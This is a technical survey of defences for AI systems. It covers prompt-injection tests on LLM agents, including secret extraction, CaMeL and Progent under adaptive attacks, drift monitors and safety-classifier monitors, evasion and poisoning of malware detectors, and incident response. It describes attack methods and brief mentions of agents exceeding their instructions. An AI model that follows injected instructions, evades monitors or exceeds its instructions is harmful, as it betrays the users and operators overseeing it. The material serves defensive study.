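Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in April, described in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an access token, into a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round and learned from the replies. It made more than 20,000 attempts across nine configurations, including one with no defence.

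| Defence used alone | Round in which the attacker extracted nearly everything |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Filtering the model's replies | Never, in 500 rounds |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the model's instructions, even when an attacker has manipulated the model into revealing a password. No secrets leaked in 15,000 further attacks on the two configurations that included the filter, one with the filter alone and one with all the defences combined.

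The result covers only known secrets repeated word for word. The filter and the scoring program both look for exact text, so a password that is encoded or spelled out letter by letter could pass the filter without being recorded as a leak. Given this design, a result at or near zero leaks is expected. The test also provides little evidence about information that has no fixed wording, such as a customer's medical history. The attacks also came directly from the user rather than from hidden instructions, and filtering replies does not stop an agent from deleting a file.

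The other defences were more useful together than they appear in the table. When the researchers combined them all without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored high enough to contain even one secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. They also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions, which protects against coded leaks too. A separate program can hold the password and use it on the agent's behalf.

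### Limits on actions

Instead of trying to recognise an attack, an operator can restrict what a hijacked agent is able to do. CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the work between two models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes. For the request to summarise email, it works as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, summarises them and shows the result.
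2. A second model reads the messages and writes the summaries. It has no access to tools and cannot change the program.
3. Ordinary code runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks fixed rules before each action.

The hidden line cannot make the agent forward invoices, because the program contains no step that sends anything. If the user had asked the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email, an attacker who controlled that email could still have supplied a false address. To catch this, the rules can require the user's approval for any address that comes from untrusted material.

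Progent leaves the agent as it is and checks each proposed action against rules about which tools it may use and with what arguments. For example, the rules might allow the agent to read email but not send it. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can update them during the task, so an attacker could try to manipulate that model.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks. Their adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised. The table gives the share of attacked tasks on which the attacker succeeded, averaged over three runs.

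| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the test was small. It used eight user requests of each type and a single handwritten attack, and the email and calendar tasks could not show any benefit because the attacks failed even without a defence. The adaptive attack may also have been weak. Its overall success rate was lower than the standard attack's, perhaps because the disguise made the agent less likely to follow the injection. The authors work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind.

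Ma and colleagues provide broader evidence from ten defences and five models. With GPT-4o-mini, their adaptive attack succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent, which limits an agent's actions, and 28.0% against PIGuard, a detector. CaMeL, which also limits actions, gave the best protection overall. Limits on actions therefore have a better record than detectors against attackers who adapt, though nobody has yet tested these limits as thoroughly.

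These limits work badly when a task requires untrusted material to determine what the agent does. For example, a user might ask an agent to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to the calendar. Asking the user to approve each action is safer, but people who see many requests may start approving them without reading. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that most systems trust everything the user types, so a user who pastes in text from a web page can let an injection get past the rules.

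### The cost in lost work

A defence can stop an attack by also stopping the agent from completing the user's task. He, Wang and colleagues measured both effects on Qwen3-4B, using five standard attacks. In the table, attack success is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without an attack |
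|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL (limits on actions) | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

When the detectors find an injection, they discard the whole document, including the information the user needs. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the work can exploit this by planting text that sets off a detector. The trained agent can ignore the injection and use the rest of the document, which is why it completed more tasks under attack than the undefended agent.

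The detectors' effect on tasks without an attack is less certain. They did not reduce task completion in this test, but in the AutoDojo tests PIGuard and another detector reduced completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. The more documents an agent reads, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If a detector wrongly discards 1% of harmless documents and a task requires 20 of them, 18% of tasks will lose at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

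Estimates of Progent's effect on task completion also vary. Ma and colleagues found that it reduced completion by at most 7 percentage points without an attack. In the June test, it reduced completion under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The small model in that test also had to write the rules, which may explain part of the loss.

An operator should therefore measure the loss on the agent's own tasks before choosing a defence. Criminals wrote much of what the imagined agent reads when it investigates suspicious files for analysts. If the agent needs an analyst's approval to erase a disk, a line hidden in a malicious file cannot make it erase one without that approval. The line could still lead the agent to report that the file is harmless, because the rules have to allow it to write reports. The operator should not release a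 file based on the agent's report alone.

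## Monitoring for change and retraining over years of operation

An operator chooses thresholds and defences using data from one period, but the hypothetical malware detector has to work for three years. To keep it accurate, the operator needs a monitor that detects changes soon after they start and rarely raises a false alarm.

### False alarms over three years

The simplest monitor is a statistical test run once a day. The operator compares the day's files with a reference collection and raises an alarm if the difference is so large that chance would produce it on only 1% of days. Over three years (1,095 days), this gives about 11 false alarms even if nothing changes. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^1,095, or more than 99.99%.

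A stricter threshold solves only part of the problem. To keep the chance of any false alarm in three years below 1%, the operator could set the daily false-alarm rate at 1%/1,095, or about 0.0009%. But a small, lasting change may never look extreme enough on any single day to trigger an alarm. The operator would also have to decide in advance how many tests to run, and using the detector for a fourth year at the same daily rate would raise the total chance of a false alarm above 1%.

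### Betting against normality

A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence from one file to the next, and the operator can check it at any time. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one, like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets.) Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a version that works as follows:

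1. Collect n reference files from normal operation and score how unusual each one looks.
2. Score each new file in the same way. Its p-value is (1 + the number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1).
3. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by 0.5·p^(−0.5) after each file.
4. Raise an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

With 999 reference files, a new file that scores below only nine of them has a p-value of 10/1,000, or 0.01.

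| p-value | Wealth multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

If α is 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000. Four files in a row with a p-value of 0.01 raise wealth from 1 to 625, and a fifth raises it to 3,125 and sets off the alarm. A single strange file cannot set off the alarm on its own, because the lowest possible p-value multiplies wealth by only 15.8.

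The bet is fair because p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when new files are exchangeable with the reference files, which makes the average multiplier ∫ 0.5·p^(−0.5) dp = 1. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 1,000 therefore has an average wealth of at most 1. If the chance of reaching 1,000 were above 0.1%, that average would exceed 1. So the chance is at most 0.1% however long the monitor runs, a result called Ville's inequality.

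The operator can use other bets too. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves the same limit for any bet whose multiplier averages at most 1 and never increases as the p-value rises. The operator can also change the bet from file to file, as long as they choose it before seeing the next p-value.

### Changed files in the reference pool

In the classical version of the method, each new file joins the reference pool after its test. This keeps the p-values independent while nothing changes, but it weakens the evidence after a change. Suppose that from some point on, every file scores higher than all 999 files in the original pool. The first changed file has a p-value of 0.001. After 1,000 changed files have joined the pool, a typical new one has a p-value of about 0.25, which leaves wealth unchanged. A change this large would set off the alarm within a few files, but the same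 dilution can hide a smaller change.

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, avoid this by comparing every new file with a fixed reference collection. But any oddity in that collection then affects every p-value. If it contains too few high scores, ordinary files will keep getting low p-values and wealth will grow even though nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues therefore subtract a correction from each bet. The correction covers the likely error in the collection but slows detection.

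In September 2026, Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out the exact odds and removed the need for a charge. The n reference scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps. With nine reference scores there are ten gaps, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls into the top gap, that gap is probably wider than average, so the chance that the next score falls there rises from 1/10 to 2/11. For the new file number t,

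chance of falling into gap j = (1 + earlier new scores in gap j) / (n + t)

Bets against these odds are fair. In nine simulated settings, the method needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than Shaer and colleagues' method to detect a change in 80% of runs.

The bet still has to suit the type of change. A bet that scores will rise or fall misses a change that makes them more extreme in both directions. Kuang and Xia added a bet on the scores' distance from the middle of the scale, which detected nearly all such changes within 1,000 observations. An operator can split the starting wealth between the two bets.

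They also proved that a small reference collection limits what any monitor can detect unless it makes assumptions about the data. If scores follow a bell curve whose mean moves by d standard deviations, and the false-alarm limit is 5%, then

chance of ever detecting the change ≤ Φ(d√n − 1.645)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given position. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the maximum is 26% with 100 reference files and 94% with 1,000, even if the monitor runs forever.

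### Long quiet periods

Wealth tends to shrink while nothing changes, because the multiplier averages 1 only through rare large wins. The natural logarithm of wealth falls by 0.193 per ordinary file on average, so after a day of 10,000 ordinary files, the imagined operator would need about 1,200 files in a row with a p-value of 0.01 to reach the threshold.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solved this in October by dividing the starting wealth among many gamblers. A new gambler starts betting with each file and keeps their share untouched until then, so one of them always starts just after the change and has lost nothing. If that gambler has a thousandth of the starting wealth, they must multiply it by a million for the total to reach 1,000. This takes nine files instead of five, each with a p-value of 0.01.

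In simulations, the median detection delay of the method by Shaer and colleagues rose from 24 observations for an immediate change to 216 for a change after 4,000 observations without one. The new method was two to four times faster after the longest quiet periods. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, it took 51 observations to detect the corruption instead of 245. Liu and colleagues also proved that some slowing is unavoidable, because if a monitor limits the chance of a false alarm over unlimited time, its delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the quiet period's length.

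### Files that arrive in related batches

These guarantees fail when files depend on each other. Suppose five customers submit the same unusual but harmless installer. Each copy might have a p-value of 0.01, so together they would set off the alarm.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how much dependence between outcomes can increase false alarms. They monitored forecasts made 96 steps ahead, where consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, a valid monitor should raise an alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs in which nothing changed. The monitor they tested raised one in 2 or 3 runs when the outcomes were independent and in 58 or 59 when they overlapped.

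Testing only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in this controlled case. On real data, the same spacing reduced the share of tests with an alarm from 63–67% to 3–4%, although some of that drop may be because the monitor had far less data. The imagined operator could count near-identical files once and take only one file per customer per hour.

Han and colleagues also found that monitoring a model's errors can fail to reveal a lasting change if the model keeps updating itself. The updating model adapted to the change within 96 steps, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. An operator who retrains the detector every week could therefore keep an old version running just for monitoring, which would take another 10,000 evaluations a day.

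### Harmless change and missing labels

The detector may still classify changed files correctly, so an alarm about changed inputs does not mean that it is making more mistakes. Accuracy can also fall without an alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), only a small fraction of conformal martingales detected a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

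With labels, an operator can bet on the errors themselves. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, multiply wealth after each labelled case by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is the loss, ε is the highest acceptable average loss and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose the operator will accept missing 10% of malicious files and sets λ to 2. Each malicious file that the detector catches multiplies wealth by 0.8, and each one it misses multiplies wealth by 2.8. At a miss rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1. If the miss rate rises to 30%, wealth will typically pass 1,000 after about 45 malicious files.

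This monitor has to track errors on malicious files separately, because if the detector began to miss all 100 malicious files a day, its overall error rate would rise only from 1.05% to 1.99%.

Forty-five malicious files arrive in half a day, but their labels may take much longer. If the operator waits 30 days for a second antivirus scan, the alarm will come about a month after the change. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the number of labels needed.

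One approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors and monitor those predictions, which *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) traces to work from 2024. But the second model may fail on the same unfamiliar files as the first. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead estimates the running error rate from a few true labels. *WATCH*, by Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful ones. It also identifies whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed or the inputs have moved outside the range of the earlier data.

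In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues proposed using old, labelled data to recreate an observed change. Suppose the share of files in a new format has risen from 5% to 20%, and the feature extractor has started leaving one field blank. The operator can give old files in that format more weight, blank the field in some of the old files, and measure how each change affects accuracy. If only the blank field causes errors, repairing the extractor will help more than retraining. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of both current performance and the benefit of a repair.

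### Monitoring safety classifiers

Late labels are also a problem for safety classifiers, which screen requests to language models for harmful content. Leong tested a monitor on four of these classifiers under five types of shift in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (June 2026). The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams without a shift.

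The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts, counting only runs in which it raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 requests. The shifts were easy to detect, though, because the reference requests were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful. The test therefore measured how well the monitor detected a change in the mix of requests, not a loss of accuracy.

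False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on varied traffic as on the traffic used to set the threshold. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic corrected this. A real service needs this step because its normal traffic varies with time of day, language and type of customer.

Leong also tried to correct prediction sets after an alarm by giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new requests. For three of the four classifiers, this changed nothing and gave no warning, because the program that calculated the weights distinguished old requests from new ones perfectly and so gave every old example the same minimum weight. Reducing each request's description to 32 numbers raised coverage for two of the classifiers by 20.5 and 33 percentage points on one type of shift.

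Another silent failure affected older reasoning models used as safety monitors. These models write hidden reasoning before they answer. When the operator allowed only 16 tokens, three models returned no valid score for any of 100 requests, and the software around them recorded a default score instead. With OpenAI's o3, half of the harmless requests got a valid score at 46 tokens, but harmful requests with an attack attached needed 117. Operators should therefore treat empty replies as failures and count them.

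### Prediction sets that adapt

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, keeps correcting prediction sets instead of raising an alarm. In a later form that Timans and colleagues describe, the cut-off ψ changes after each labelled case:

new ψ = old ψ + γ(miss − ε)

A set scores 1 if it leaves out the true answer (a miss) and 0 otherwise. ε is the target miss rate and γ is the step size. With ε = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss raises the cut-off by 0.009 and a correct set lowers it by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels out nine correct sets, and the cut-off stays level only when 10% of the sets miss.

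In the earlier malware example, the cut-off was 0.85 and each set included every family with a probability of at least 15%. Twelve misses in a row would raise the cut-off to 0.958 and lower the minimum probability to 4.2%. A file with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% would then get a set of three families instead of two.

The method works even if the files are not exchangeable. Adding up all the changes to ψ over T cases gives

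average miss rate − ε = (final ψ − first ψ) / (γT)

The cut-off cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Above 1, the set includes every family, so there are no misses and the cut-off falls. Below 0, the set is empty, so every case is a miss and the cut-off rises. With γ = 0.01, the average miss rate over 10,000 cases is therefore within about one percentage point of the target.

That average can hide long runs of misses followed by sets that are much too large. With a larger γ, the rule reacts faster but set sizes are less stable. The rule also needs the true answer for each case, so if labels take 30 days to arrive, it would adjust today's sets based on last month's errors. Jiang (2026), in *Score-Based Diffusion Priors for Adaptive Conformal Inference under Distribution Shift*, reports sets 6% to 39% smaller than those of existing adaptive methods on real data, with coverage within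 one percentage point of the target.

Adaptation can also hide a model's failure. If the detector can no longer tell malware families apart, coverage may stay at 90% because the prediction sets have grown to include most of them. The operator should therefore monitor set size as well as coverage.

### Natural change or attack

A monitor of the whole stream can easily miss an attack. The criminal in the threat model sends ten files a day, 0.1% of the total. If some files have a p-value of 0.01 and the rest are ordinary, wealth under the bet used earlier tends to grow only when the low-p-value files make up more than about 11% of the stream. Smaller bets can detect rarer changes, but they take longer, and a well-disguised malicious file may still have an ordinary p-value.

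An alarm shows that files have changed but not why. The method in *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) can divide the evidence between a change in how common each label is and a change in what files with a given label look like. Either change could be natural or deliberate, and that distinction is unclear for malware because its developers change their files partly to avoid detection.

The circumstances of a change can help an operator judge whether it is natural or an attack. A change that begins on the day of a software release and affects thousands of customers is probably natural. A series of slightly different versions of one file, all from a few linked accounts, looks more like an attack.

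Comparing the system's outputs with those of a second system can also help detect attackers who do not expect the check. In Leong's tests, an attack aimed at one safety classifier got 49 harmful requests past it, and a second classifier flagged 37 of them. But when the attacker knew about the comparison and targeted two related classifiers, 11 of 20 attacks ended with both scores below the threshold.

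### Testing in time order and rejecting unfamiliar files

Before relying on retraining, an operator can replay several years of old files to see how well it would have worked. Splitting the files randomly into training and test sets would make the detector look better than it is, because it could learn from malware newer than the test files. In 2019, Pendlebury and colleagues set out rules against this in the TESSERACT framework. McFadden and colleagues summarise the rules in *DRMD*: all training files must be older than the test files, the test files must all come from the same period, and the share of malware must be realistic.

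TESSERACT also introduced a score called area under time, which averages performance over the whole test period:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (P_k + P_(k+1)) / 2

Here P_k is the score in month k and N is the number of months. Monthly scores of 80, 60 and 40 give (70 + 50)/2 = 60. The monthly score is usually F1, which has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

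Rejecting unfamiliar files can slow the decline. *DRMD* trains a detector to choose between "harmless", "malicious" and "reject", with a penalty for rejecting files it would have classified correctly. On one set of Android apps, a simpler version without the built-in reject option had an AUT of 61. Rejecting 400 files a month that it was uncertain about raised this to 75. The higher score excludes the rejected files, which someone has to review. The paper cites older estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's app store and that an average company can review 80 files a day by hand.

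The rejected files can then become training data. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to network traffic. It rejects traffic when the probability of the predicted class is below that class's threshold. When it detects a change, it retrains the model on recent traffic. It also examines traffic in smaller batches when changes are frequent, to react sooner, and in larger ones when traffic is stable, to save computation.

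Retraining a model only after detecting a change can save work. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with never retraining and with retraining at regular intervals. Across 400 experiments with four types of model, retraining after a detected change was far more accurate than never retraining. It was only slightly less accurate than regular retraining and required training fewer models. The best method detected changes in the ratio of outliers to ordinary files, which requires no labels.

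### Keeping up with change while resisting attack

A detector that keeps up with new malware may still be easy to fool. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) tested detectors for both adaptation to new malware and resistance to attack, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. Its attack program adds pieces of code from harmless apps to a malicious one without breaking the malware. The program learns from experience which pieces to add and when to try the result on the detector.

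Detectors became easier to evade as they aged. The attacker saw only their verdicts and had 20 tries to alter each malicious file that they had caught in its original form. Of these files, 79% of those from the year after training evaded detection, as did 95% of those from three years after training.

The researchers then compared five ways of maintaining seven types of detector over three years. In a routine update, the detector learned each month from 400 newly labelled files, chosen because it was uncertain about them. Adversarial training added attacked versions of malicious files to the original training data. The last method also added attacked versions of the latest malware to every monthly update. In the table, attack success is the share of malicious files that got past the detector.

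| Maintenance | Average F1 over time | Attack success: attacker sees confidence scores | Attack success: attacker sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Routine updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then routine updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Updates with new and attacked files | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

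A detector's ability to keep up with change was largely separate from its ability to resist attack. Routine updates nearly doubled the F1 score but did little to stop attacks, while adversarial training helped stop attacks but did little for the F1 score. Routine updates also weakened the resistance of a detector that had already been adversarially trained, and about 20% of attacks then succeeded. Only updates that included both new and attacked files preserved both abilities.

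The low attack success rates come from attack programs that learned their methods at the start and kept them for three years while the detectors changed. In a separate test, an attacker who could train against the hardened detectors succeeded with 9.9% of files instead of 0.1%.

New tools helped attackers even more. When the researchers repeated the adversarial training with only half of the available code pieces, an attacker limited to the same half succeeded with 8.7% of files, but one who had all the pieces succeeded with 91.3%. A defender therefore has to add both new malware and new attack techniques to the training data.

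Even the best F1 scores in the table are low. For example, a detector that catches 49% of malware and is right in 49% of its alarms would score 49. Adversarial training reduced the average first-month score from 80.4 to 74.8, although it slightly improved the three-year average.

The imagined operator's five analysts would need less than two days a month to label 400 files. Attacked versions need no extra labels, because adding harmless code to known malware does not make it harmless. Most of the additional expense would be the computation needed to generate these versions.

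### What retraining resets

A retrained detector gives different scores to the same files, so the operator has to recalculate everything derived from the old scores, including the temperature, the cut-off for prediction sets and the monitor's reference scores. Barrett and colleagues therefore recalibrate whenever they retrain.

When a new version is released every week, an audit of 20 files a day is too slow to collect 1,000 new calibration files for each version. The operator can reuse audited files from the previous seven weeks if none of them are in the new version's training data. However, the older files may no longer represent current ones.

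Each restart of the monitor also adds another chance of a false alarm. With 156 weekly versions and an alarm threshold of 1,000 for each, the total chance of a false alarm over three years could be as high as 15.6%. Raising the threshold to 15,600 limits that chance to at most 1%. The higher threshold delays detection only slightly, since it takes six files in a row with a p-value of 0.01 to pass it, rather than five.

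Automatic retraining also gives attackers a way to poison the training data. An attacker who can set off the alarm may be able to choose when the detector retrains, and may have submitted many of their own files just beforehand so that it trains on them. Hennhöfer and colleagues keep the alarm separate from the response in their software, so the operator can investigate the alarm and check where the recent files came from before using them.

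Choosing files by uncertainty creates another vulnerability, because an attacker can send files designed to confuse the detector. At ten files a day per account, two accounts could fill all 400 places in a monthly update. Correct labels would prevent direct poisoning, but the detector would learn little about other new malware that month. The operator can limit the attack's effect by capping each account's share of the places and choosing some of the files at random.

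## Recovering after an attack

When an attack succeeds, the operator has to stop the damage, repair the system and show that the repair worked. Recovery may start with a monitor's alarm, a customer's complaint or an analyst's discovery.

Official guidance for attacks on AI is unfinished. NIST (2025) revised its general guide to computer security incidents in April 2025. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed updating such guidance for attacks like prompt injection and data poisoning, with separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the update as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term US agencies now use for AI.)

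The most recent official procedure is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST wrote in October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its ten voluntary practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They mainly concern agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker's help, but many of the preparations also apply to attacks.

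| Step | What the operator does | What the operator needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Cuts permissions and switches to a fallback | A tested fallback, and someone on duty with authority to use it |
| Preserve | Saves logs, data and model versions | Logs that go back far enough, stored where the system cannot alter them |
| Find the cause | Replays the failure | Provenance records and an isolated copy of the system |
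| Repair | Removes what the attacker changed | Clean copies of the model and data |
| Test | Repeats the attack and tries new versions of it | A trusted test set and results from before the attack |
| Restore | Returns work to the system in stages | Criteria for continuing or turning back |
| Report | Informs customers, authorities and other operators | Contacts, legal deadlines and a severity scale |

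### Containing the attack and keeping the evidence

Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation from the technology investor In-Q-Tel. Brennen therefore recommends that, before deployment, every system have a short-term containment plan, which sets out what to do with the system during those weeks.

The five analysts working with the imagined malware detector could not replace it. They can review 240 files a day, so one day's 10,000 files would take them almost 42 days. A simpler fallback is to release files without review only if they exactly match a list of known harmless ones. If the list covers 98% of files, the analysts have to review the other 200. The previous version of the detector is a riskier fallback, because it may have learned from the same poisoned data.

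Containing an agent means revoking its passwords and access tokens and blocking its network connections. This is faster if all its traffic already passes through one monitored gateway, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend.

Waiting for a manager's approval to shut down a system may give the attacker time to do more damage. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warns that attackers are using AI agents to increase the speed and scale of intrusions. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that the agency urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation. The warning concerns attackers who use AI, but an operator whose own AI system is under attack also benefits from having decided in advance who may shut it down.

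Shutting a system down can destroy evidence, such as the contents of an agent's working memory. The operator can avoid this by disconnecting and pausing the agent's machine instead of deleting it. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems*, a framework from an industry coalition, lists the records an operator should already be collecting: prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to memory. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, recommends logging AI traffic separately so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system started an action.

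The logs have to cover the whole attack. If the operator deletes them after 90 days, nobody can trace a poisoning campaign that began six months ago. Brennen says the response policy should also include a chain of custody for affected systems and data, and guidance on whether to watch an attacker or intervene. Watching may reveal more of the attacker's accounts, but it also gives the attacker more time.

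Operators must send some reports before they finish repairing the system. Customers who received malware need to know immediately, and the law may set a deadline for notifying an authority. Sharing details with other operators is usually voluntary, and CISA published a playbook for it in January 2025.

### Finding the cause

Investigators should first check for ordinary faults, such as a broken feature extractor. In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI failures found that 95% did not involve an attacker. That figure is old and leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or reported, but it is a good reason not to assume an attack.

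| Type of attack | Where the fault lies | Useful test | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The submitted file | Undo the suspected changes and scan the file again | The detector's weakness to that kind of change |
| Poisoning | The training data and every model trained on them | Scan the file with older versions of the detector | The data and the model |
| Hijacked agent | Material the agent read or saved | Repeat the task with and without that material | Permissions, memory and anything the agent changed |

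In an evasion attack, the detector should flag the file again once an analyst removes the harmless code that the attacker added. The training data are still sound, so the operator does not need to return to an earlier version. The operator can add the file and altered copies of it to the next training set.

If poisoning is the cause, older versions of the detector may catch a file that the current one misses. Suppose the operator has kept all 156 weekly versions and the verdict on the file changed only once. The operator can then find the week of the change in at most eight tests by testing the middle version, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on.

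The change could still be due to randomness in training. To check, the operator can train five models with the suspicious records and five without. If all five trained with the records miss the file and the other five catch it, the probability of that split by chance is 1 in 252. This result would show that the records caused the failure but not that anyone planted them, so the operator also has to check where they came from.

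To find out how an agent was hijacked, investigators work backwards through the log from the harmful action to the material the agent read before its plan changed. They then repeat the task in isolation, several times with the material and several times without it, because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. They also need to search the agent's saved notes, because if it stored the injected instruction there, restarting it with the same memory could let the attacker hijack it again.

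### Returning to an earlier version

Sample and Eggers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections*, argued that poisoning appeals to attackers partly because AI systems cannot recover from it quickly. The fastest repair is rollback, which means returning to a saved version of the model. That version has to predate the first poisoned record, which may have arrived long before the first symptom.

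Suppose the poisoning of the imagined detector began eight weeks before anyone noticed. Rollback then removes eight weeks of learning about new malware and any improvements in resisting evasion. The operator also has to rescan the 560,000 files that arrived in that time, because the poisoned versions may have released some malicious ones. Rollback is therefore best used as a temporary repair while the operator prepares a new version.

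### Retraining without the bad data

Retraining from scratch without the bad records removes their influence completely if the operator finds them all. The operator already retrains the imagined detector every week, so this repair requires only one extra round of training. But if the operator built the detector on someone else's pretrained model, retraining on clean files may leave a backdoor in that model intact.

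For a large model, full retraining may cost too much. An older design called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the cost by training a separate model on each part, or shard, of the data, much like Levine and Feizi's voting system. With 20 equal shards, removing one bad record means retraining one model, or 5% of the system.

The saving shrinks quickly when there are more bad records. If m records fall into S shards at random, each shard has a (1 − 1/S)^m chance of receiving none of them. The expected share of the system to retrain is therefore

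1 − (1 − 1/S)^m

For 20 records and 20 shards, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Bad records | Expected shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Sharding therefore works better for occasional deletions than for poisoning campaigns, unless the operator has kept each customer account's records in a single shard. In that case, one malicious account affects only 5% of the system. Using more shards also reduces retraining, but Levine and Feizi found that it lowers accuracy.

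Saving each model at several stages of training reduces the work further. If a shard's training has ten equal stages and the bad record entered at the eighth, the operator can restart from the copy saved after the seventh and repeat only 30% of the shard's training, or 1.5% of the whole system's.

### Removing the influence of bad records

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model. Researchers developed it mainly for people who ask a company to delete their data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PDLRecover*, distinguish exact unlearning, which gives the same predictions as retraining without the records, from approximate unlearning, which allows a small difference:

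| M(x) − M′(x) | < ε

Here M and M′ are the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models, and ε is the largest acceptable difference. The condition applies to inputs x in the dataset, so a model could meet it on every file the operator checks and still respond to a trigger in a new file.

The evidence that approximate unlearning removes poison is weak. Pawelczyk and colleagues found in 2024 that it often failed. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the bad records, was among the methods that fell short at removing backdoors in those small-scale tests.

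An unlearning request can be an attack. For example, an attacker can plant poisoned records along with others that cancel their effect, then ask the operator to delete the canceling records so the poisoned ones take effect.

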